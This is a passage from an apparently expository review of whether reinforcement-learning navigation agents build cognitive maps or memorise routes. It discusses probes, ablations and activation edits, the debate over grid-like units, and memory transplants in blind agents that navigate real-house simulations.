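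Blocked paths separate the algorithms better, but the result depends on how many trials the agent has had. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested rats, people and simulated agents on 25 layouts of a maze with removable floor sections, with ten trials on each. Model-free agents lingered near the barrier and often failed when the new route initially led away from the goal. Agents with a successor representation made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends within a few trials. Model-based agents did best overall but also made some poor choices early on, because they had to explore to correct their model. Neither a failure on the first trial nor a success on the tenth is therefore enough to show whether an agent has a map. The successor representation gave the best account of 70% of the human trials and 60%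 of the rat trials.

A detour test can better separate a map from a habit when the barrier blocks a stretch that two paths share. Tolman and Honzik's maze has a short, a medium and a long path to the food, and the short and medium paths share their final stretch. If the barrier is on that stretch, a rat that has learned to try the medium path whenever the short one is blocked will run into the barrier again, while a rat that knows how the paths connect can go directly to the long one. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduced the rats' choices with simulated animals that learned the layout and planned their routes.

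An agent can go to a moved goal only if something informs it of the move. If the agent can see the goal, it may steer towards it, which requires no map. Many agents receive a description of the goal as an input, so experimenters can ask for something that was never a target in training. *Latent learning* (2025) reports such a test in simulated mazes. Agents learn to find 15 objects in each maze and repeatedly pass five others, which become the goals in the test. Failure is hard to interpret because an agent might have stored an object's location without learning to treat that object as a goal.

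Outcome devaluation is difficult to apply to artificial agents. A rat that has eaten its fill values the food less, but a network with frozen weights usually receives no signal of what the food is worth, so it will run to the goal whatever it has learned about the maze. The test makes sense only if the agent receives the current value as an input, or can discover it during a run and remember it. Even then, if the value changed many times during training, the agent may have learned a separate habit for each value.

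Experimenters can also override some of the agent's actions or randomly repeat its last action (known as sticky actions). An agent that follows a fixed list of turns soon ends up in the wrong corridor, while one that responds to what it sees can recover with or without a map. This test therefore separates open-loop from closed-loop control.

### Strategies in a simulated water maze

In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu and Borisyuk trained small recurrent networks to find an invisible platform that is always in the south-east corner of a square arena. The agent sees the colour and distance of the wall along each of 12 lines of sight. It can turn left or right, step forward or stay still. It starts at a random position and heading, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the platform within 200 steps.

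Liu and Borisyuk drew each run as an image and trained a classifier to sort the images into five classes:

| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Stuck | Barely moves from the start |
| Circling | Loops around the arena on a track likely to cross the platform eventually |
| Corner test | Runs to a corner, often the one ahead, then corrects its course |
| Indirect | Reaches the platform after a few detours |
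| Direct | Heads almost straight for the platform |

They counted the last three as spatial strategies. The classifier was correct about 80% of the time, and over 90% when it only had to distinguish spatial from non-spatial runs.

How often agents used each strategy depended on the landmarks. When each wall had its own colour, almost all runs became direct. When the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall, circling was common early in training. Direct runs and corner tests later replaced much of it, though some agents still circled at the end. Circling almost disappeared in agents that also had to predict something simple about their position or heading, such as which wall they were facing.

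The shape of a single run can be misleading. When all four walls had the same colour, the agents could not tell the corners apart and had to check them one by one. About a quarter of their runs still counted as direct, because the first corner they checked happened to be the right one. Another quarter counted as corner tests and half as circling, although the same policy produced all the runs.

Liu and Borisyuk also found units that were more active in certain places or when the agent faced certain directions. Agents with stronger place or direction coding took more direct routes to the platform, and the relationship was closer for direction. This makes sense when the platform never moves, since an agent that can reliably head south-east has much of what it needs to find it. The agents reached one location from many starts, as place learners do, but without a test that moved the platform,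 we can't tell how much they had learned about the rest of the arena.

### Learning a shortcut by practice

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) bases another task on the dual-solutions paradigm, a test of human navigation. People walk a set route around a maze several times and note the objects they pass. They then have to find particular objects, and experimenters count how often they cut through the maze instead of following the route.

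In the simulated version, an invisible goal lies at the end of a corridor. The agent can always reach the corridor by a long route. It can sometimes also enter through a gap in the middle of the corridor's wall, which is open with probability p in each episode and otherwise closed by a pink panel. Each agent trains with a single value of p.

All the agents quickly learned the long route. When the gap was open, agents trained at p = 0.1 used it about half the time by the end of training, and those trained at p = 0.3 or more used it nearly every time.

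Tolman's shortcut was a path the rat had never taken, whereas these agents could practise theirs during training. They trained for 6 million steps after they began to learn, which is at least 30,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. Even at p = 0.1, the gap would have been open in about 3,000 of those episodes. Whenever an agent went through the gap and reached the goal, training strengthened the actions that had led there. An agent can learn "if there is no pink panel, go through the gap" as a response to a cue, without a map. A closer match to Tolman's experiment would train an agent with the gap always closed and then record what it does the first time the gap is open.

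Liu and Borisyuk recorded the 64 units of the recurrent layer at 36 points during training and measured how consistently each unit responded to nearby positions. This position coding improved quickly and levelled off at about the time the agents mastered the long route, but their use of the shortcut kept rising, so stable position coding was not enough to produce the better strategy.

With training, fewer units responded most clearly to the goal's corner, and more responded to the entrance of the long route. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the goal's exact location matters less once the agent knows the route. The change resembles the shift from place to response learning in rats, although nobody tested these agents for such a shift.

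To look for plans, Liu and Borisyuk compared the layer's activity before the agent entered the corridor between runs where it later used the gap and runs where it took the long route. The agent passed through many of the same positions in both, but the overall patterns of activity differed, and the difference grew with training. The difference might have grown because better agents chose different routes and so saw different things. To check, the researchers replayed one agent's recorded actions through all the networks, so that each received the same views. The difference still grew with training.

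Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the population of units encodes the trajectory the agent intends to follow, as well as its current position. The replay shows that training changes how a network responds to the same journey, but the activity may reflect the journey so far. An agent heading for the gap has made different turns and faces a different direction from one heading for the long route's entrance, and a recurrent network can record both. The agent was also not choosing its actions during the replay. Disabling the units that distinguish the two routes could show whether the agent's choice depends on them, but Liu and Borisyuk left such experiments to future work.

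### How tasks and actions shape the code

*Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2022) tests how an agent's internal representation of space depends on its task and its available movements. In the guidance task, the goal is an unmarked spot that never moves, and coloured walls serve as landmarks. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marks the goal and moves to a random position every ten trials.

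The agent could have two sets of actions. With the allocentric set, it moves in, or turns to face, one of six fixed directions in the room. With the egocentric set, it steps forward or turns 60 degrees to its left or right. Agents that had both sets came to prefer allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric actions for aiming. Agents that had only one set could learn either task, but they developed different units:

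| | Allocentric actions | Egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Place-like units, active at one location whichever way the agent faces | No place-like units |
| Aiming | Few place-like units | Mostly units tuned to the cue's distance and direction from the agent |

On the guidance task, agents learned at similar speeds with either set of actions, so performance in training hardly revealed this difference. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then started the agents from the 20% of locations left out of training. Agents with egocentric actions reached the goal less often, and the gap grew with arena size. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng think these agents had essentially memorised actions for particular views.

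The agents with place-like units generalised better, but they did not plan. They learned action values by a version of the temporal-difference update, so they were allocentric, model-free learners. Actions such as "go north" also made their task easier, because they leave another system to work out which way the body must turn.

### Reading a position from activations

Since several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, researchers also look inside the network. A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the agent's east–west position x, from a list of activations a:

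estimated x = w · a + b

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in w, then sums the results and a constant b. Researchers fit w and b to some recorded runs, then check the probe's estimates on other runs. The agent's network stays the same.

A probe can predict an agent's position accurately even if the agent has no map. If the agent always follows the same route at the same speed, the number of steps since the start determines its position. The probe could then be decoding a step count, which an agent might need to follow a memorised list of turns. To rule this out, researchers have to test the probe on runs with other starts, speeds or routes, where the same count corresponds to different places.

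The probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. If a probe works equally well on the raw input, such as the distances to the walls, the network may only have passed this information on. Another baseline is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. A probe may recover position from this copy too, because it still mixes its inputs and, if it is recurrent, retains traces of earlier ones. If the probe is more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained copy, that is evidence that training has made the position easier to read.

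A control task tests whether a probe could be memorising answers rather than reading them from the agent's internal state. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this method in 2019 for probes of language models. In a maze, researchers could assign a random label to each distinct view and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe learns these labels as well as it learns positions, its success with positions may come from memorisation and is weak evidence of a map.

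A probe can do some of the computation itself, especially if it is a neural network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a complete grid and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. They then trained probes to identify each cell's contents from activations at formatting tokens after the drawing. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of cells and a small neural network for 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the neural network's higher accuracy may partly come from its own computation.

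They addressed this problem more directly by training probes to predict the model's next ten moves. Each probe had to predict all ten at once, so it could not use its early predictions to work out the later ones. Larger probes did not consistently do better than smaller ones, as they might have if the probes had been solving the maze themselves.

### Changing the activations

A probe shows that information is present in a network, and a causal intervention can show whether the network uses it. Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) discusses an experiment in which researchers paired the activity of rats' hippocampal place cells during sleep with rewarding brain stimulation. The rats later headed for the corresponding locations, which suggests that the cells help to guide behaviour.

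In ablation, the simplest intervention in a network, researchers silence chosen units, for example by setting their activations to zero, and measure how much worse the agent does. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used a related method, adding noise to units of each type. Noise in place-like units did the most damage in the guidance task with allocentric actions, while in the aiming task, noise in a single unit of any type ruined performance. Damage can disrupt a network in many ways, so a drop in performance is informative only if similar damage to other units does less harm.

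Editing activations is a stronger test because researchers can use it to predict a particular new action. Suppose an agent in the plus-maze has learned to reach the east arm from the south, and researchers have found where it stores which arm it came from. As the agent reaches the junction, they change the stored arm from south to north. A place learner that relies on this information should now turn left, while a response learner should still turn right.

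With a linear probe, the smallest edit that changes the estimate to a chosen value x* is:

new a = a + (x* − estimated x) w / |w|²

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The probe always outputs x* after this edit, so the evidence comes from what the agent does next. A random edit of the same size should not have the same effect. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from a run in which the agent or goal was somewhere else.

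### When the map and the behaviour disagree

A network may contain a readable map that does not influence its actions. In the shortcut task, for example, the recurrent layer feeds both the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts future reward, so its position coding might serve only the prediction. A habit may also control the choice while the map remains available, as in Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats.

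An edit that has no effect does not prove that the map is unused, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the agent or goal had been moved, patching a single layer at the formatting tokens had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they patched all layers, either at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the answer. The model might use the map that the probe found, or it might reread the drawing of the grid each time it chooses a move.

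An agent with a good map can still behave badly because it plans poorly or is drawn to something other than the goal. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of the grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those grids were towards the key.

Other mistakes might be sensible moves on an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode the model's internal map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They attribute many of the model's failures to an inaccurate internal map. However, the model's moves were right more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so some of the errors in the decoded map probably came from the probe. In the most maze-like grids, only 37.4% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map, so an inaccurate map does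 not explain most of the failures there.

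## Do grid-like units show that an agent has a map?

Some artificial networks develop units that resemble grid cells, which are among the best-known spatial cells in the brain. Using such units to argue that an agent has a map requires separate evidence that the units exist, that they encode the agent's position, and that the agent uses them to reach its goals.

### How a repeating code can point to a goal

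A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor, whereas a place cell fires at only one or a few. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. They come in a handful of groups called modules (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*). The cells in a module all have the same lattice, but each cell's copy is shifted, so together they cover the floor. The lattice spacing differs between modules.

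Several grid-cell modules together can show which spot an animal is in, but a single grid cell's activity cannot, because the cell fires in many spots. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor in whole steps, and three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps. Each module stores only the remainder when the agent's position is divided by that module's period.

| | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
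| Agent at position 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal at position 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Goal minus agent | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For period 4, 1 − 3 gives −2, which is the same as 2 on a cycle of four. The only number from 0 to 59 with remainders 1, 2 and 0 is 10, so the goal is 10 steps ahead. The code repeats every 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, so the goal could also be 50 steps behind, but not if the corridor has only 30 positions.

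With one unit for each remainder, 12 units can distinguish 60 positions. A code with one unit per position would need 60 units, and the units for 7 and 17 would not indicate how far apart those positions are, so the agent would have to learn the distance separately. With remainders, the same subtraction works for any two positions, even if the agent has never travelled between them.

The code is also easy to update, because one step forward adds 1 to every remainder wherever the agent is. For example, (1, 3, 2) becomes (2, 0, 3), the code for position 8. Dorrell and Whittington argue that the cells in a module share a lattice because the same rule for path integration then works everywhere.

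In two dimensions, each remainder becomes a position within a repeating tile, and the subtraction gives a vector, the straight-line direction and distance to the goal. Following this vector is called vector-based navigation. Calculating the vector requires several periods, because with period 3 alone, a difference of 1 could mean 1, 4, 7 or 10 steps. An agent can use the vector to head for the goal from a new starting point, as a place learner does, but not to plan a detour, because the vector contains no information about walls.

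### Grid-like units in a trained network

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, tested whether a network would develop a grid-like code through training. They simulated a rat foraging in a square arena 2.2 metres across. At each step, a recurrent network received the rat's speed and rate of turning and had to keep track of the rat's position.

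The training was supervised, so the researchers supplied the correct output at every step. This output was the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, not coordinates. Each place cell was most active near its own randomly chosen spot, and each head-direction cell was most active when the rat faced a certain way.

A layer of 512 units lay between the recurrent units and the output. At each training step, the researchers silenced a random half of this layer. This technique, called dropout, is a form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages a network from relying on overly specialised solutions.

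After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. The researchers gave each unit in the layer a grid score, which is high if a map of its activity has the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal lattice. They counted a unit as grid-like if its score exceeded a threshold taken from shuffled maps, and 129 of the 512 units met this criterion. Their grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, as if the units formed three modules. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, grid-like units appeared every time and made up 23% of the layer on average. None appeared without regularisation such as dropout.

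Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported a similar finding. Their network had only 100 recurrent units and learned to output its x and y coordinates, with penalties for large weights and high activity. Some units became grid-like, while others were active along a wall (border units) or in parallel bands. The border units appeared before the grid-like ones, as they do in young rats.

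However, this network's lattices were roughly rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas rats often have triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that the rats' experience of other enclosures might explain the difference, and proposed testing rats raised in a single square enclosure.

### From a position code to a goal

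Banino and colleagues then built their network into a reinforcement-learning agent with a first-person view of its surroundings. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* explains that errors in path integration accumulate. The agent therefore also received position estimates from its camera images about 5% of the time.

A second recurrent network chose the agent's actions. It received the current activity of the position layer and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal. It could therefore learn to compare the two, although nobody programmed it to subtract one from the other.

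In a square arena, the agent had to find an unmarked goal that moved between episodes. Each time it reached the goal, the researchers moved the agent to another random location, and it usually went straight back to the goal.

After the agent's sixth visit to the real goal, they replaced the stored goal activity with activity recorded at another point in the arena. The agent headed directly for that point and circled there, although the spot was empty. This intervention shows that the agent uses the stored activity as a description of where to go.

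The experiment does not show that the grid-like units matter, because Banino and colleagues swapped the activity of every unit in the layer. They call this activity a "grid code", but only 21.4% of the units were grid-like in this agent. The rest included units tuned to borders and head direction.

Two other results have the same limitation. Without the stored goal activity, the agent's average score fell to 123, not much better than the 112 of a standard agent with no position network. The researchers could also decode the distance and direction to the goal from the network that chose the actions, more accurately than in a comparison agent that received the activity of the simulated place cells instead.

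Only the silencing experiment singled out the grid-like units. The researchers first trained an agent with a random 20% of its goal inputs switched off at any time, so that it could cope with missing units. They then silenced the 25% of units in the stored goal activity that had the highest grid scores, and compared this with silencing a random 25%. They predicted that losing the grid-like units would do more harm to the agent's performance and to its representation of distance to the goal, and they report that the results fit this prediction.

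The comparison between silencing grid-like units and silencing random ones has two weaknesses. The researchers excluded units strongly tuned to direction from the random set, but they don't report doing the same for the grid-like set. Grid-like units also responded more consistently to location than direction-tuned units did, so the agent may have needed reliable spatial units, whether or not they were grid-like. A better control would silence other units that encode position equally well.

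### New corridors and open doors

The agent also learned to navigate mazes with several rooms and a layout that changed every episode. In one version, doors opened and closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. It reached the goal more often than the comparison agents and an expert human player. Only the agent with the grid network did well in larger mazes without further training.

Two more mazes tested shortcuts. In a straightened version of Tolman's sunburst maze, only one of five doors was open at first. When the researchers opened the others, the agent usually took the most direct routes. In the second, they kept the shortest corridors closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent could neither enter them nor see inside. Once the doors were open, it used the shortest corridor, while the agent with place-cell inputs did not.

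This is better evidence of a novel shortcut than Liu and Borisyuk's experiment, in which agents could practise their shortcuts. But as in the animal experiments, taking a shortcut does not show what the agent knows about the layout. The agent had often practised with doors that opened and closed, so it could have combined a vector to the goal with a rule such as "take the open door closest to that direction". Banino and colleagues describe it as combining vectors with a way of avoiding barriers. A more revealing test would be to open a new door that faced the goal but led to a dead end. An agent that knew how the corridors connected could avoid the door, while one that relied on the vector would probably go through it.

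### Where the pattern comes from

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the network type, training method and form of output. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a high grid score. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have made grids more common. These proportions are therefore not estimates for networks in general.

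Whether grid-like units appeared depended most on what the networks were trained to output. They did not appear when the output was ordinary coordinates, polar coordinates or the activity of place cells with simple bell-shaped responses. They did appear for some versions of a response shape in which each simulated place cell was excited near its centre and inhibited in a ring around it, but real place cells do not have this inhibitory ring.

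The effect of the ring can be understood by treating the place cell's response as a sum of waves. In one dimension, suppose the response is a narrow bump of height a₁ and width σ₁ minus a wider bump of height a₂ and width σ₂. The strength of the wave with frequency k is then proportional to:

a₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − a₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

Without the wider bump, the strength is greatest at k = 0, where the wave is a flat line, so no spacing stands out. If the narrower bump has height 1 and width 1, and the wider one has height 0.5 and width 2, the two terms cancel at k = 0. The strongest wave is then at k ≈ 0.96, which repeats about every 6.5 units of distance. Hidden units that repeat at this spacing are an efficient way to produce the required output, so training favours them.

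If both widths double, the spacing doubles too. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dependence in their networks, where the width of the simulated place cells set the spacing of the grids. Almost every network had only one spacing. This is a problem for the theory of vector-based navigation, because a single period leaves the distance to the goal ambiguous, as period 3 did in the corridor.

When the researchers made the simulated place cells more realistic, with different sizes and several active spots each, the networks tracked position just as well but did not develop grid cells. Small details also affected whether grids appeared. Earlier papers had described an inhibitory bump as tall as the excitatory one, but their code used a different function. Networks trained on the published description did not develop grids.

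### The reply

Earlier work by Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and their co-authors was one of the main targets of this criticism. Their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), presents the inhibitory ring as one of two conditions for hexagonal grids. The other is that the units' activity cannot be negative. In their experiments, broad bell-shaped targets produced square grids, and adding the ring produced irregular patterns. When they also ruled out negative activity, hexagonal grids appeared.

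The same conditions produced hexagonal grids in a simple network that did no path integration, so Sorscher and colleagues accept that grid cells alone do not imply path integration. Both sides agree that the choice of target matters a great deal. Sorscher and colleagues think it explains when and why grids arise, while the critics think it shows that researchers built the pattern into the task and then presented it as a result of learning to navigate.

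Sorscher's group and its critics also disagree about how easily grids appear. In a separate reply, Sorscher's group said that their theory already accounted for the critics' results and that the grids were robust to changes in the width of the simulated place cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that Sorscher's group had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. They found that between 8 and 20 cm, grids appeared at some widths but not others, even though the networks still tracked position well.

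The reply also came with code for a network that developed square lattices from simple bell-shaped targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on a high dropout rate and particular training settings. With little or no dropout, the lattices disappeared but path integration was no worse.

Sorscher and colleagues also criticized the 2018 agent's position network. They found that its units had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise, so it may not have had grid cells at all. The network also stopped tracking position when the simulated rat left the training arena. Their own network, trained with a penalty on large weights, kept tracking position there.

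Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like activity in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. A high grid score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents space, and even weaker evidence that it has a map.

### Which units keep track of position?

Sorscher and colleagues found that silencing the units with the highest grid scores made path integration much worse, while silencing the lowest-scoring units had comparatively little effect. They concluded that the grid cells do most of the path integration and that the less regular units help turn the result into place-cell activity.

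Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) studied the same type of network in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* and reached a different conclusion. They trained the network in three environments, each with its own arrangement of simulated place cells. Of its 4,096 recurrent units, 604 were mostly active in parallel bands. The joint activity of these units formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Two angles fix a point on a torus, so the point can represent position within a tile that repeats in two directions. Only 56 of these units were also among the 604 with the highest grid scores, fewer than expected by chance.

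Silencing the units with the highest grid scores did about as much damage as silencing random ones, while silencing the band-like units did far more. Removing 200 of the band-like units broke down the torus and left the network with almost no ability to track position.

It is not clear why the two studies disagree. Schøyen and colleagues compared the grid-like units with random ones, which is a fairer baseline than the lowest-scoring units. They also trained their network in several environments rather than one, which might have changed what each unit did.

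Dorrell and Whittington describe a 2025 analysis by Chu and colleagues that may explain why the band-like units matter. In this account, the trained network splits path integration into two one-dimensional problems, and a separate group of band-like units tracks movement along each direction. The network then combines their activity into grid-like units because these help it produce the required place-cell output. If this is right, the grid-like units encode position but do not calculate it.

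Path integration is also possible without grid-like units. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that does it using other spatial units, and blind navigation agents have formed maps without grid-like units. The absence of these units is therefore no evidence that an agent lacks a map.

### Where the theory stands

Dorrell and Whittington argue that, despite the dispute, most of the literature now supports one account of why brains have grid cells. In this account, grid cells encode position accurately and make path integration easy, within biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates.

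Several grid modules are worthwhile only when neurons are scarce, the code must support path integration, and the readout can respond to particular combinations of active cells. If the only aim is to represent position efficiently, place cells do better, because all the cells in a grid module confuse the same sets of locations. Place cells are also best when neurons are plentiful, even if the code must support path integration. When neurons are scarce and path integration is required, a single grid module works best with a linear readout, which only adds up weighted activities. This may explain why so many trained networks have just one grid spacing, since their outputs are usually linear.

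Networks can develop several modules under other conditions. Dorrell and Whittington report that Schaeffer and colleagues, who had criticized the earlier models, later achieved this by adding several constraints to the training. One constraint rewarded codes that kept different positions distinct, and another preserved short distances.

On the original dispute, Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for finely tuned settings a decisive objection, because the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned that real place cells lack the inhibitory ring. For similar reasons, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

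The evidence that grid cells matter for path integration is stronger in animals. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which mice became worse at path integration after a genetic change disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. They conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use different mechanisms, so the role of grid cells in a mouse does not establish the role of similar-looking units in an agent.

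### Matching the experiments to the claims

The false-goal experiment is the strongest evidence that an artificial agent uses an internal code for position, but it tested the whole layer. The evidence about the grid-like units themselves is weaker.

| Claim | Supporting experiment | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-like units exist | Sorscher and colleagues obtained clear hexagonal grids | The grids depend on the chosen target output |
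| They carry position | Silencing the highest-scoring units in the same network disrupted path integration | Schøyen and colleagues found this no worse than silencing random units |
| The agent uses them to reach goals | Banino and colleagues silenced them in the stored goal activity | The random control spared direction-tuned units |

The first two experiments used networks that estimated position but never chose an action. The third used an agent whose grid-like units may be hard to distinguish from smoothed noise. So no single network supports all three claims.

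A more direct test would edit only the grid-like units in an agent's stored goal activity, shifting the location they encode by a known distance. In the corridor example, adding 1 to each of the goal's remainders changes (2, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 3), the code for position 18. If the agent went to the shifted location, it would be using the grid-like units to find its goal. If it went to the original location, the other units would be enough to guide it.

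## When does a navigation agent build a map, and when does it memorise a route?

Before their agent had to find anything, Banino and colleagues trained part of it to report the agent's position. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues tested whether an agent trained only to reach goals would form a map. They made their agents blind to stop them steering by landmarks.

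### Crossing a house without sight

The agents move through computer models of real houses. At the start of each episode, an agent receives the goal's coordinates relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. It can step forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agent senses only its own motion. The simulator adds up its movements without error and gives it its exact position and heading relative to the start. The agent therefore does not need path integration, and it has enough information to work out the straight-line direction to the goal. It gets no information about the walls until it runs into them.

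The policy is a standard recurrent network with no part designed for mapping. The agent trained in 483 houses for about 2 billion steps, earning reward for shortening the remaining walking distance and for reaching the goal. The test was 1,008 trips in 18 houses it had never entered, with goals up to 30 metres away.

The agents reached the goal on 95.1% of these trips. To measure path efficiency, the researchers divided the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the agent's path, counted failures as zero, and averaged the results. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 62.5% for that trip. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An earlier agent with a depth camera succeeded about as often (94.0%) but took more direct paths (83.0%).

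The researchers also tested the Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it can head for the goal again. It cannot determine whether to follow the wall left or right, so the researchers supplied the better direction each time. With this help it reached every goal, but its efficiency was only 46%.

The Bug algorithm can succeed in new houses without a map, so an agent's success there is not evidence that it has one. The blind agents took shorter paths than the Bug algorithm, which suggests that they used more than local rules, although better local rules could also explain the difference. Like the Bug algorithm, the agents spent most of their time near walls. They had no sense of touch, but a forward step that moves an agent less than usual implies a collision. A linear probe of the network's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether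 the last step had hit something, and with 96% accuracy using only ten of the memory's 3,072 values.

### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory reached by rebuilding it at every step from only the most recent observations. An agent with only the latest observation still had its position, its heading and the goal, but it almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

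The figure of 1,000 steps is approximate because the trained agents had never worked with a memory that began midway through a trip. The researchers therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These agents did better than the original agents with the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

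An agent could use a long memory to store a layout, a route or a list of collisions. To learn more about what the memory contained, the researchers gave one agent's memory to another. They took the idea from a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

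In the simulated version, one agent travels from a start to a goal. A second agent then sets out from the same start with the first agent's final memory. The two agents have the same design, but the researchers train the second separately to use such memories. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit. The researchers left out trips on which the first agent had failed, which alone would raise the first agent's average to about 66%. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. The trained agent's memory raised efficiency by 13 points over both, and the success rate by 4 points. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one, so training had changed what the network stored about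 a trip.

The transplanted memory was just as useful for going back from the goal to the start. This is evidence against a stored list of turns, which would have to be reversed for the return. The second agents also crossed parts of the floor that the first had not. On trips where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path on the way out and 0.55 metres on the way back. One step is 0.25 metres, so this looks more like cutting corners than finding new corridors.

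### Floor plans and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the real one, calculated as the area marked in both plans divided by the area marked in either. The overlap averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory.

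When an agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. If the agent had never touched the second wall, the network must have added it from what it had learned about houses in general. The researchers acknowledge that the plans can therefore contain more than the agent remembered.

The agents' memories also left out some information about detours, which are stretches of path that roughly form a loop. The researchers marked the detours in 216 trips. They found at least one in 62% of the trips, and a detour lasted 101 steps on average. A network trained to work out an agent's earlier positions from the agent's memory did worse for positions on a detour.

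The second agents may take shortcuts partly because the memory they received retains little of the detours. An agent with a full map would also skip the detours, but it would still know what was there if the goal moved. The second agents only had to travel between the original two points, so the experiment does not show whether they could have reached a third. The memory may be closer to one of Tolman's strip-maps than to a broad map.

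Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any representation of space that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They do not claim to meet O'Keefe and Nadel's stricter definition, which requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where that point is.

The evidence is weaker for agents that can see. When the researchers drew floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, the overlap was 40.1%, slightly worse than the 42.9% for an untrained network. On a different measure, which gave floor and obstacles equal weight, the trained agent scored higher, at 61.8% to 53.1%. The transplant was inconclusive because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves little room for improvement. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that vision gives an agent easier ways to succeed. For example, an agent that can see a doorway does not need to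 remember it.

### An agent that knows only one house

As a control, Wijmans and colleagues kept the same network and training method but trained each agent in a single house and gave it its position and goal in coordinates fixed to that house. In the main experiment, the coordinates were measured from the agent's starting point in each episode.

The experiment used three houses. The agents always reached the goal in the house where they had trained, and their paths were almost the shortest possible, with 99% efficiency. They did not learn to follow walls, and they never reached the goal in new houses.

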